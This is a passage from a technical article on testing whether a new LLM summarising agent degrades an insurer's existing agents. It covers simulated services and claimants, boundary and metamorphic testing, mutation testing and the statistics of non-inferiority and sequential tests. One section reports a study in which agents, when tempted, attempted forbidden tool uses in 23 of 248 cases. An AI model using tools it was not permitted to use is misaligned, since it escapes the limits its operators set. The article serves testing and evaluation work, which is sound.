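Such mocks take work to build. *ClawsBench* (2026) imitates Gmail, Slack and three other services, each backed by a database. Checking the imitations against responses from real accounts revealed 11 recurring kinds of bug and 65 quirks of the real services. StrongDM describes similar copies of Okta, Jira, Slack and Google's office tools in its *Digital Twin Universe*. The company says it can run thousands of scenarios an hour on them, including failures too dangerous to try on the real services.

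A middle course is to simulate the tools with an LLM that has more information to work from. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator access to the original run, a copy of the code from the right date, past tool responses and read-only connections to live services. They then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

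Claimants are harder to imitate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 LLMs playing customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which LLM played the customer.

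Using the same simulated claimants in every arm cancels out their biases only if those biases affect each arm equally. If the new agent causes letters to state the wrong excess, claimants who never argue will accept them, and the arm with the new agent will look as good as the baseline. Some of the simulated claimants should therefore have instructions to dispute what they receive.

### Too many combinations

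The insurer has only five incumbents. With 20 incumbents, there are 20 ways to group the new agent with one of them, but 190 ways to group it with two (20 × 19 / 2). A full copy with every agent running includes all 190 groups at once. Testing smaller groups still helps to find which agents caused a change in behaviour and to expose mistakes that another agent normally corrects.

The dependency map removes many of these groups. If two incumbents don't read what the other writes and share no limit, testing them together adds little to testing each with the newcomer. If the map links 30 pairs of incumbents, 30 groups remain. If the map is missing a link, a group that needed testing could be left out.

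Suppose the engineers can run each of the 20 incumbents either live or as a mock. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible arrangements, but with combinatorial test design, eight are enough to test every pair of incumbents in all four states (both live, both mocked, and each live without the other). In one arrangement, all 20 are mocks. For the other seven, the engineers give each incumbent a different set of four arrangements in which it runs live. There are 35 ways to choose four from seven, which is enough for 20 incumbents. Any two sets of four out of seven overlap, so every pair runs live together at least once. Because the sets are different but equal in size, each incumbent in a pair also runs live without the other at least once.

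Testers call such a list a covering array. It can miss faults that occur only when three particular incumbents are present together, and testers still have to run each arrangement repeatedly.

Neither technique determines which claims to run. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that, unlike with ordinary code, you can't tell directly from a change to an LLM agent which test questions it affects. The paper instead estimates the full score from past results and part of a new run, but it doesn't test whether such estimates catch regressions.

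### How long a run should be

The summariser can read its own mistake back from a customer letter only after the claimant has replied. If replies take nine days on average, a week-long test will hardly ever capture this loop. Even a 15-day test, the length Akkil and colleagues used for their simulated towns, would give the average claimant time to reply only once.

A simulated clock that jumps forward whenever all the agents are idle can run a month of claims in much less time, but this distorts anything that depends on real time. For example, making a month's model calls in an afternoon would constantly hit the limit of 600 a minute, which production comes close to only on Monday mornings. The engineers should raise the limit for the month-long simulation and test the original limit separately at normal speed.

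Effects that travel through stored notes may take months to appear, so the engineers can start the test with notes that already contain a year of the summariser's output. To create them, they run the summariser over last year's closed claims and let the nightly job copy the results into the notes. These notes won't include whatever the incumbents would have written differently during that year, so the test probably understates the effect.

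A reasonable minimum is three passes around the longest loop on the map that the engineers can't shorten this way. They should also plot the difference between the arms day by day. If the difference is still growing on the last day, the run was too short. Slower effects are still possible even if the difference has levelled off, so the engineers should report the length of the run with the result, as in "no regression found within 30 simulated days".

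### A test plan for the summariser

The insurer first tests the fraud check, triage and letters agents on saved summaries, which takes few resources, and fixes any problems it finds. It then runs a full copy of its production system three times. All figures are illustrative.

| | Thirty-day run | Monday-morning run | Aged-notes run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Effects of content, rerouting and loops | Effects of shared limits | Effects through stored notes |
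| Arms | Baseline, repeat baseline, newcomer | All four, including the stand-in | Baseline, repeat baseline, newcomer with a year of summaries in the notes |
| Starting state | Stores from the day before the first claim, fixed model versions, simulated clock, raised call limit | The same stores and models, real time, 600 calls a minute | As for the thirty-day run, apart from the aged notes |
| Cases | 1,000 past claims with established decisions, including 60 long repair reports, plus cases chosen for difficulty | Every claim from one busy Monday, at its original time | 200 claims from returning claimants |
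| Measures | Every line of each incumbent's page, the route each claim took, and the share of claims with no mistake by any agent | Refused calls, waiting times, skipped searches of past claims, correct decisions | Payments to the right account, and which notes the payments agent retrieved |

The thirty-day run uses claimants' recorded replies until a letter differs in substance from the original. From then on, a simulated claimant replies, and one in five simulated claimants disputes the letter. Each arm runs several times, and the number of runs depends on how small a loss the insurer needs to detect.

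When a claim goes wrong in the newcomer arm, the engineers have to find out where. Shah's method goes back to each step in turn, has the unchanged agent decide again, and runs the case forward many times. The outcome was settled at the last step where deciding again clearly changes the result. Shah has checked this only on artificial examples with known causes. The method also needs mocked tools so that the repeated runs don't pay the same claim again.

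## Testing boundary cases

The insurer's thirty-day run adds some cases, chosen because they are difficult, to its 1,000 past claims. Many of the added cases should be boundary cases, which lie at or near a point where an agent's correct action changes. The payments agent pays claims up to £5,000 and sends larger ones to a person, so a claim for £5,000.01 is a boundary case, unlike one for £800.

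Software testers have long concentrated on such points. In boundary-value analysis, a tester divides the possible inputs into ranges within which the program should treat every value alike, then tries values at, just below and just above the edge of a range. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, describe it as one of the most widely used techniques, because it is fairly simple and very effective at finding a common type of defect. For the payment limit, the tester would try £4,999.99, £5,000.00 and £5,000.01. The second test would fail if a programmer had written "less than" instead of "at most", and only the first would fail if the programmer had written "equal to".

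### Six kinds of boundary

The payment limit is a number, but many of the boundaries in a population of agents are not.

| Boundary | Claims test | Correct result | How the summariser could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | Claims for £4,999.99, £5,000.00 and £5,000.01 | Payments pays the first two and sends the third to a person | It rounds £5,000.01 to £5,000 |
| Edge between two agents' remits | Triage needs to know what a physiotherapy invoice charges, and then whether the charge is plausible | Triage asks the summariser the first question and the fraud check the second | Its registry entry attracts both questions |
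| Escalation to a person | A claim with a police warning, and the same claim after the police withdraw the warning | The fraud check refers the first and may clear the second | It mentions the withdrawal in both cases |
| Full queue or timeout | The provider refuses the fraud check's search of past claims twice, and then three times | After two refusals the last retry succeeds. After three, the fraud check skips the search | Its traffic makes a third refusal common |
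| Missing or conflicting input | The policy gives an excess of £500, and the summary gives £500, £250 or nothing | The letters agent quotes £500, except that it stops for a person when it sees £250 | It repeats the £250 until a second document agrees |
| Permission limit | Payments asks the letters agent when it last wrote, and then what the summary says about bank details | The letters agent answers the first question and refuses the second | It puts the details in a record that the letters agent can read |

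A new agent can create boundaries as well as disturb existing ones. For example, triage now has to choose between the summariser and the fraud check when a document looks odd, and no existing test covers that choice.

A tester can check a numeric limit with values just above and below it, but an agent's remit has no such numeric steps. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) treats a boundary as pairs of inputs that are close together but belong to neighbouring ranges. This definition also works for a remit, because the tester can take one case and alter a single fact or phrase so that the correct action changes.

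The wording of a request can affect an agent's behaviour more than the designer intended. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, tested an agent that was meant to hand users who preferred Spanish to a Spanish-speaking agent. They had a model write requests that should trigger the handover and revise them after each failure. The agent answered the first three requests itself, twice in Spanish and once in English. It handed over the fourth, which asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish. A tester who tried only the fourth request would have concluded that the handover worked.

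### Why small shifts appear here first

A slight change in an agent's input reverses its decision only if the case was already near the threshold. Suppose the fraud check gives every claim a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and refers those that score 0.70 or more to an investigator. Suppose also that the summaries sound slightly more reassuring than the documents and lower every score by 0.03. The fraud check still clears a claim that used to score 0.40 and still refers one that used to score 0.95. The decision changes only for claims that used to score at least 0.70 but less than 0.73. The fraud check now clears these, although the insurer's policy requires a referral for every one of them.

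If 1% of claims fall in that range, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Most other samples contain only one or two, which would be hard to tell from noise. In a suite of 100 claims spread evenly from 0.65 to 0.75, about 30 fall in the affected range and are reversed.

For a small shift, the share of decisions that reverse is roughly

f(t) × Δ

where f(t) is how densely cases cluster at the threshold t, and Δ is the size of the shift. In production the density is 0.01 / 0.03, or about 0.33. In the suite it is 1 / 0.10, or 10. The suite therefore magnifies the shift 30 times.

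Testing boundary cases also magnifies noise. Suppose each score also varies between runs in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two runs without the summariser would then disagree on about 22 of the 100 claims, with 11 moving in each direction. If the second run included the summariser, about 30 claims would move from referred to cleared and only about two the other way. The total rises by less than half, but nearly all the changes are now in one direction. The engineers should therefore count each direction separately and compare both counts with the repeat baseline.

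Before anyone quotes the 30% as a forecast, the engineers have to convert it back to production. They divide the scores into bands and calculate

overall reversal rate = Σ w_b × r_b

where w_b is the share of production claims in band b and r_b is the reversal rate there. If claims are spread evenly through the band from 0.65 to 0.75, it holds about 3.3% of them (0.01 × 0.10 / 0.03). No claim outside the band changes sides, so the overall rate is 30% of 3.3%, or 1%.

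That is below both the five-point tolerance for a listed group of claims and the two-point tolerance for all claims. But every reversal is a missed referral. The fraud check used to refer 76 of the 1,000 claims it received each week and would now miss ten of those, or about one in eight. The head of fraud's page sets a limit on unnecessary referrals but no separate limit on missed ones, and this result is a good reason to add one.

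The conversion depends on how scores are distributed. If the model tends to output round numbers, many claims may score exactly 0.70, and a shift of 0.01 would reverse the outcome for all of them. Narrower bands would reveal this clustering.

### Finding boundaries that no document states

The 0.70 threshold is at least written down. Many of an LLM agent's boundaries are not, and the agent may not respect those that are. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish expected boundaries, which come from a specification or an analyst, from the actual boundaries of the program as it runs. To find the actual ones, they look for pairs of inputs with a high value of

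distance between the outputs / distance between the inputs

A high value means that a small change in the input caused a large change in the output. Testers do not need to know the correct output beforehand.

They tested the date library of the Julia programming language, which is widely used and well tested. The library gives 31 December of a 15-digit year as the latest possible date, but it accepted the following day. When the researchers entered 31 December of the following year, it raised no error but gave the day of the month as 28.

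*Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) describes an automatic search for such pairs that needs neither a specification nor the program's code. The search compares outputs by length alone, yet it found many boundaries, both expected and unexpected. Length would be a poor measure for the insurer's letters agent, whose letters differ in length every time. Comparing the decision, the tool called or the agent consulted would work better.

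Engineers can also search by hand, varying one feature of a real case until the decision changes. Suppose a ten-page repair report has a suspicious date on its last page, and the fraud check refers the claim. The engineers insert harmless pages before the last one until the report has 80, and the fraud check clears it. They try 45 pages next and keep halving the gap, which locates the change within seven tries. The decision changes at 50 pages, where the summariser stops reading. The fraud check's documentation doesn't include this limit because it belongs to the summariser, a separate agent.

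Binary search finds the boundary reliably only if the decision changes once between the two starting cases. Each case tested also needs several runs, since one unrepresentative result would send the search in the wrong direction. An agent's referral rate will often fall gradually across the boundary, for example from 95% at 40 pages to 10% at 60. Engineers can record the page count at which the rate passes 50% and compare it with and without the new agent.

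Production logs are a good source of realistic near misses. The insurer could collect claims that scored within 0.03 of the threshold, payments just under £5,000, searches that succeeded on the last retry and decisions that a person overturned. The repeat baseline supplies more without extra runs. If two identical arms produce different results for a claim, that claim is probably near some boundary, even if nobody can say which. Logs that predate the summariser can't include near misses at the boundaries it creates, so the engineers have to write those cases themselves.

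### Relations between paired cases

For many boundary cases, nobody can say with confidence what the right decision is. Metamorphic testing can still check these cases by altering a case and testing whether the two results are consistent. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the original case the source input and the altered one the follow-up input. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how their outputs should compare. One relation in *LLMORPH* (2026), a testing tool for language models, is that adding random spaces to a question should not change the answer.

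*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) adds that the outputs are comparable only if the prompt is the same for both inputs. The insurer should therefore alter the claim but not the agent's instructions.

*AgentAssay* proposes relations that an agent's behaviour should satisfy. For example, reordering the documents an agent retrieves should not change the facts in its answer, and reordering its tools should not change the result of a task with a clear solution. The second relation matters whenever adding a new agent to the registry changes the positions of the existing entries.

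A noisy agent will sometimes break a relation that it normally satisfies, so *AgentAssay* applies a tolerance to any rise in the violation rate, as it does to a fall in the pass rate. The insurer can compare arms in the same way, using relations such as these:

- If the documents in a claim change order, the fraud check's decision stays the same.
- If the sum claimed rises and nothing else changes, the suspicion score does not fall.
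- If the record gains an accurate summary of a one-page document that the fraud check reads anyway, the decision stays the same.

Suppose reordering the documents changes the decision for four of 200 claims without the summariser and for 19 with it. This is probably because the summary is mostly about whichever document comes first. The engineers have found a fault without working out the right decision for any of the 200 claims.

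These relations are more sensitive when the source claims lie near the threshold, where a small disturbance can reverse a decision. Claims with known answers are still needed, because a fraud check that gave every claim a score of zero would satisfy all three relations.

### What boundary coverage leaves out

A team with many boundary cases may want to know how many boundaries it has missed. *AgentAssay* offers a measure called boundary coverage:

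C_boundary = |B_tested| / |B|

Here B is the set of tool boundaries. Each boundary is a tool parameter with its minimum and maximum values, or representative extremes if the parameter is text. B_tested contains the boundaries for which at least one recorded run called the tool with a value at or near an extreme. If an agent's tools have 12 such parameters and the tests cover nine of them, coverage is 75%.

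The measure can show that no test uses an empty list or a very long name, but a suite can score highly without testing any of the boundaries that matter most. Suppose the insurer's payment tool accepts any sum from £0.01 to £1,000,000. Tests at those extremes count towards coverage, but a test at £5,000, where the payments agent's correct action changes, does not. The measure also counts a call even if the agent should not have made it.

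Boundary coverage measures tool parameters but not handovers between agents, which is a larger omission when testing agent populations. The physiotherapy questions in the table would not increase boundary coverage. *AgentAssay* lists the testing of multi-agent systems as an open problem.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh fill part of this gap by drawing a workflow as a graph and requiring tests to reach every agent, use every permitted tool, probe every forbidden one and follow every handover. A small airline example with three agents and two tools has 13 such requirements. The insurer's five original agents have five handovers between them. The summariser's registry entry lets each of them call it, so adding this one agent doubles the number of handovers to test.

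A forbidden tool counts as tested only if the record shows a refusal, a blocked call or something similar, so the tester has to tempt the agent to use it. Across ten workflows running on GPT-4.1 mini, agents attempted 23 of 248 forbidden uses when tempted. Ordinary requests triggered only 45 of 65 permitted tool uses, even with up to five wordings for each. (The paper's abstract gives different totals, 54 of 75.) These results come from single runs with imitation tools, and they show only that an agent took a route, not that the route was correct.

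### Planting faults to test the suite

When a suite finds no regression, the summariser may be harmless, or the suite may be unable to detect the harm. Mutation testing helps testers tell which is true. They make copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and run the suite on them. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite catches, excluding any that behave exactly like the original.

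In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) applied this to the same ten workflows. They made 1,084 mutants through changes such as removing a handover, redirecting a tool, permitting a forbidden tool or deleting an agent's instructions. They ran each test three times and counted a fault as caught if at least two runs differed from the original workflow's usual behaviour. Three of their suites imitated common ways of choosing tests.

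| Suite | Faults caught through changed tool use or handovers | Faults caught through a forbidden tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Agents within two handovers of the start, with their tools | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| One visit to each agent, and one tool for each agent that has any | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| A random tenth of all possible tests | 48.8% | 40.1% |

A fourth suite, which included every possible test, necessarily caught 100% of the faults by both measures, because the researchers counted only faults that at least one of its tests had caught.

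The ordinary suites were better at detecting lost tools than gained ones. They detected 71–100% of the mutants that removed a permitted tool, because an existing test usually needed that tool, but only 49–62% of those that permitted a forbidden one. They detected 27–38% of the mutants that deleted an agent's instructions. These percentages come from one model and one framework, and the researchers acknowledge that noise may account for some individual detections. Still, there is good reason to expect the same weakness elsewhere, because an agent that gains an ability it should not have can go on completing its normal tasks.

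Both this study and *AgentAssay*, which defines mutants with altered prompts, tools, models or contexts, put the fault in the system under test. To test for effects on existing agents, the insurer should put the fault in the new agent and check whether the existing agents' tests fail. The engineers can start by exaggerating unwanted behaviours that the summariser has already shown in its own tests.

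| Habit planted in the summariser | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Omits the date of every repair estimate | Fraud check: estimates dated one day before and one day after the accident |
| Rounds every sum to the nearest £100 | Payments: the three claims around £5,000 |
| Calls every claim routine | Fraud check: the claims scoring from 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Claims expertise in fraud in its registry entry | Triage: the two physiotherapy questions |
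| Rewords its summaries without changing any fact | None |

The last row is a control. If a harmless rewording sets off the alarms, they are too sensitive to be useful.

A test may also pass despite the habit it was meant to catch. Either the test is too weak, or the incumbent is not vulnerable to that habit, perhaps because it opens the original documents. The recorded steps will often show which explanation is correct. Once a test catches a habit, the engineers can make the habit less frequent to measure the test's sensitivity. They might omit the date from every summary, then from one in ten, then from one in 100. If the test starts passing at one in 100, a pass can't rule out a fault that rare.

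### Where boundary suites mislead

A boundary suite overstates average harm, so its raw results should never appear in a release report without the conversion to production. The suite also can't distinguish a 0.06 drop in fraud scores from a 0.20 drop, because any drop of more than 0.05 puts every claim in the suite that used to qualify for referral below 0.70. It can also miss large errors in claims that score far from the referral threshold. If the summariser occasionally mixed up two claimants' documents, a claim's score could fall from 0.95 to 0.20, but the suite contains no claims that score 0.95.

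A random sample can catch errors of that kind if they are common enough. According to Dobslaw and colleagues, early studies questioned whether boundary-value analysis was better than random testing, but later work found that it could detect more faults. The insurer can use both methods, since its 1,000 past claims already cover ordinary cases.

Boundary cases also go out of date. If the insurer raises its payment limit to £7,500, the three claims around £5,000 no longer test a boundary, and all three should be paid automatically. The engineers can avoid this by generating the amounts from the current limit. Changes in scoring are harder to notice because nobody edits a threshold. For example, a new model version might score every claim 0.05 higher, which would move the suite's claims away from the threshold. The engineers should rescore the suite in the baseline arm before each test and replace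 the claims that have moved.

A boundary test usually checks one claim at a time, so it misses effects that build up slowly or come from many decisions together. For example, if the policy allows an agent to refer a doubtful claim or not, each extra referral can pass its test, but together the extra referrals can lengthen the investigators' queue until urgent claims wait behind doubtful ones.

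## How many runs are needed, and what the results allow one to say

Suppose the engineers run the baseline arm and the newcomer arm ten times each, with 20 injury claims in every run, and the fraud check decides 93% of the claims correctly in both. They could not conclude from this that the summariser has no effect on injury claims. Even if the summariser had lowered accuracy by five points, the most that the fraud check's page allows for a listed group, a test of this size would show no fall about one time in six. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares AI agents with people at software reverse engineering, makes the general point that a test for a difference cannot show that two groups are the same. "No significant difference" may mean that the effect is small, or only that the test was too small to detect a larger one.

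### Pass, fail and inconclusive

*AgentAssay* deals with this by adding a third verdict. The framework runs an agent many times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of acceptable results. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

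To compare two versions of an agent (for the insurer, two arms of the test), *AgentAssay* uses this rule:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Fail | The p-value is below α, and the observed difference is at least δ |
| Pass | The p-value is at least α, and the power is at least 1 − β |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

The p-value is the probability of observing a fall at least this large if the change did no harm. Power is the probability that the test detects a real fall of δ. The team chooses α, the rate of false alarms it will accept, and β, the rate of missed regressions. The number of cases needed in each arm is

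n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / δ²

where p_b is the pass rate in the baseline and p_c the pass rate after the change. The z values come from the standard bell curve and are 1.645 for an α of 5% and 1.282 for a β of 10%.

The formula is standard, but the rule built on it is less sensitive than claimed. According to *AgentAssay*, a test of this size will fail an agent with a true drop of δ at least 90% of the time. But a fail verdict also requires an observed drop of at least δ. If the true drop is exactly δ, random error makes the observed drop smaller about half the time. The verdict would therefore be fail in only about 50% of tests, inconclusive in about 40% and pass in about 10%.

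### Testing whether the harm is small enough

A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the newcomer makes the incumbent worse by δ or more, and approves it only if the evidence rules this out. In practice, the insurer approves if

d + 1.645 × SE < δ

where d is the observed fall and SE is its standard error, the typical size of the random error in d. The left-hand side is the upper confidence bound on the worsening. If the true worsening is δ or more, the test wrongly approves at most about 5% of the time. Too few runs make SE large, so a weak test leads to no approval instead of approval by default. *Humans vs. Machines* used such a test to ask whether agents understood a program less than one point worse than a reference group of top human performers.

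For injury claims the tolerance is five points. Detecting a fall from 93% to 88% takes

8.56 × (0.0651 + 0.1056) / 0.05² ≈ 585

independent cases per arm, with a 5% one-sided error and 90% power. If the summariser is harmless and both rates are 93%, 446 cases are enough for a 90% chance of approval. The larger number therefore covers both purposes.

The fraud check's overall tolerance of two points needs about 2,800 independent cases per arm instead of 446, because the number of cases rises with the square of the precision required. An owner who asks for a tight tolerance should see how many cases it needs before the test begins.

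### Claims that share a run

These figures assume that every case is independent, but claims in one run share stored notes, queues and a call limit. One bad note early in a run can affect many later claims. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work on surveys by Kish in 1965:

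D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per run, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between runs. With 20 claims per run and ρ = 0.1, D is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The insurer then needs about 1,700 claims per arm (585 × 2.9), or 85 runs. For a given number of cases, the confidence interval is √2.9, or about 1.7, times as wide as it would be if the cases were independent.

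The ten-run test therefore provided only as much information as 69 independent claims per arm. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) recommends reporting a design's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it would detect with a stated power. At 90% power, the ten-run test's minimum detectable effect is a fall of nearly 18 points. The paper also warns that power calculated from the observed result adds nothing to the p-value. Anyone who uses *AgentAssay*'s pass condition should therefore calculate the power to detect a fall of δ before running the test.

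The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, but measured values can be similar. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a store that an agent writes for itself, used 36 facts with ten runs on each and found a correlation of 0.077 between runs on the same fact. This gave a design effect of 1.69, which raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164. One difference between groups of runs was just significant when the runs were treated as independent (z = 1.99). After correction for the correlation, its confidence interval was −0.03 to 0.23, which includes zero.

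Adding runs helps more than making each run longer. If claims within a run have a correlation of ρ, the run is worth at most 1/ρ independent claims, however many it contains. If ρwere 0.1 throughout the insurer's thirty-day run of 1,000 claims, the run would be worth only ten. Claims filed weeks apart probably have less in common than 20 claims in one batch, so ρ may be lower. If it were 0.01, the run would be worth 91 independent claims, and seven runs per arm would provide the equivalent of at least 585.

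The insurer can estimate the design effect by repeating the baseline. If claims were independent and runs of 20 claims averaged 93%, the run scores would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If the observed standard deviation is 9.7 points, the design effect is (9.7 / 5.7)², or 2.9. A few runs give only a rough estimate. For an outcome that belongs to a whole run, such as whether a market forms a bubble, each run counts as a single case.

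Using the same claims in both arms reduces the number of claims needed. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates variation caused by differences in task difficulty from variation caused by an agent's inconsistency on the same task. Comparing the two arms claim by claim removes the variation due to difficulty. In the insurer's earlier comparison, 62 of 1,000 fraud-check decisions flipped in either direction, which gives the paired difference a variance of about 0.062 per claim. Two unrelated sets of claims would give 0.130, so pairing would roughly halve the number of claims needed.

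*EviCraft* (2026), a test of agents in Minecraft, combines pairing with repeated runs. It ran each model five times from each of ten starting worlds, restoring an identical snapshot each time. It then averaged the repeats within each world and compared conditions world by world. Its confidence interval came from a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random selections of whole worlds. The insurer could do the same, treating a snapshot of its stores and a batch of claims as the "world". *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* also prefers a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, because the design effect is only a rule of thumb.

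### Reading the result

Suppose the insurer completes 85 runs per arm. The fraud check decides 93% of the 1,700 injury claims correctly without the summariser and 91% with it. If the engineers ignored the correlation, the standard error would be 0.93 points and the p-value about 0.016, so the fall would look significant. Including the correlation raises the standard error to 1.58 points and the p-value to about 0.10. The upper bound on the fall is then 2 + 1.645 × 1.58 ≈ 4.6 points, within the five-point tolerance.

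The insurer can report, with 95% confidence, that the summariser lowers accuracy on injury claims by less than 4.6 points under the tested conditions, but not that it has no effect, since the best estimate is a fall of two points. The approval also involved some luck, because a new agent that truly lowered accuracy by exactly two points would pass this test only about 60% of the time.

Other results would support different conclusions. Each end of the range in the table is a one-sided 95% bound, and a negative fall is an improvement.

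| Runs per arm | Correct without and with the summariser | Range for the true fall | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93%, 93% | −7.1 to 7.1 points | Inconclusive, although the scores are identical |
| 85 | 93%, 91% | −0.6 to 4.6 points | Any fall is within the tolerance |
| 85 | 93%, 89% | 1.3 to 6.7 points | Accuracy fell, but perhaps by less than the tolerance |
| 85 | 93%, 84% | 6.0 to 12.0 points | Regression |

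*AgentAssay*'s rule would give the same verdicts in all four cases, but more runs can turn a pass into an inconclusive verdict. If the insurer completed 200 runs per arm and still saw 93% and 91%, the p-value would drop to about 0.03. The two-point fall would then be significant but smaller than δ, so the verdict would change from pass to inconclusive, even though the upper bound would improve from 4.6 to 3.7 points. Better evidence that the harm is small shouldn't make approval harder, which is a good reason to base the decision on the upper bound.

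### Five incumbents at once

If the engineers tested each of the five incumbents for a fall at the 5% level, and the summariser had harmed none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵, assuming independent tests). *AgentAssay* limits this chance with the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The engineers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with α/5 (0.01 here), the next with α/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction also makes real harm harder to detect. If the payments agent's p-value were 0.02 and the others were larger, no incumbent would count as worse.

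An insurer that wants to avoid approving a harmful new agent should instead require every incumbent to pass its own non-inferiority test. These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because if the summariser harms any incumbent by δ or more, the insurer approves it only if that incumbent wrongly passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The drawback is that harmless newcomers often fail. If a harmless newcomer has a 90% chance of passing each of the five tests, and the tests are independent, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing them all. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because the incumbents' results come from the same runs and usually rise and fall together. With independent tests, restoring the overall chance to 90% requires a power of about 98% for each test, which takes 58% more cases.

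Each requirement added to an incumbent's page makes this problem worse. With 30 independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. Each owner should therefore choose one or two measures that decide approval and treat failures on the others as reasons to investigate.

A correction for multiple tests makes sense when each result supports a separate claim. *Humans vs. Machines* applied one across its 18 non-inferiority tests, which covered nine agents on two challenges. The insurer would also need one if it wanted to announce which of its incumbents were unharmed, instead of making a single decision about the summariser.

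### Stopping early

Testing costs money, so engineers will want to stop once the answer looks clear. With an ordinary significance test, checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look clear causes more false alarms, because each check can produce a significant result by chance. Five equally spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate of a two-sided test from 5% to about 14%.

A sequential test accounts for repeated checks of the results as runs accumulate. *AgentAssay* uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score. In its worked example, the required pass rate is 90%, δ is ten points, α is 5% and β is 10%. Each success lowers the score by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693. The agent passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and one failure cancels about six successes.

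The example's figures don't follow from its own formulas:

| Test | Trials stated | Trials from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 109 | 190 |
| Sequential, agent at 90% | 52 on average | 54 on average |
| Sequential, agent at 80% | 34 on average | 54 on average |

The formula that gives 190 allows for error in two measured rates, while the sequential test compares one measured rate with a fixed 90%. A fixed-size test that also measured only one rate would need about 100 trials, so the sequential test cuts the number of trials by a little under half.

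The insurer measures its baseline alongside the new agent, so it needs a two-arm sequential test with interim analyses planned in advance. Because claims within a run are correlated, the engineers should update the result only after each run is complete. They can stop adding runs early, but they shouldn't cut a run short, or they will miss effects that take weeks to develop.

### What fingerprints add

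*AgentAssay* also tries to get more information from each run by comparing behavioural fingerprints, each a list of 14 features of an execution. A statistical test called Hotelling's T² compares the average fingerprint of two groups of runs:

T² = [n_b n_c / (n_b + n_c)] × (f_b − f_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f_b − f_c)

Here f_b and f_c are the two average fingerprints, and n_b and n_c are the numbers of runs. S describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together, so a difference in a usually steady feature counts for more than the same difference in a noisy one.

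The report's headline results look impressive:

| Method | Average trials | Reported saving | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 100 | None | 0% |
| Sequential | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential with fingerprints | 20.3 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using stored recordings | 0 | 100% | 94% |

These results are weak evidence for regression testing, however. *AgentAssay* is a technical report by a single author, Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, on single-agent workflows. Every agent in this experiment passed every trial, so the 78% saving shows how soon the sequential test stops for an agent that never fails. Pass/fail testing had a detection rate of 0% because there was no fall in the pass rate to detect.

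Bhardwaj also did not deliberately introduce any regressions, and leaves that experiment for a later version. Without a known change, nobody can tell whether the 86% consists of correct detections or false alarms. The report also gives this figure as 79% in its text and in one of its charts.

The full system's saving of 100% can't apply to a new agent, because no recordings exist of the insurer's existing agents working beside the summariser. The engineers have to make them. *AgentAssay* states that testing a new version for regressions requires new runs, although stored baseline recordings can reduce the cost.

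A changed fingerprint can still serve as an early warning, but an unchanged one can't replace a non-inferiority test, because the comparison may have had too few runs to detect a change.

### Rare and severe errors

A test sized to detect a five-point fall is far too small to detect errors that happen once in several thousand claims. If an error has probability p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no errors are seen, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, often called the rule of three.

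If the payments agent pays no wrong account in 1,700 independent claims, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.18%. With the design effect given earlier, 1,700 claims give as much information as about 586 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.51%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 independent claims without an error.

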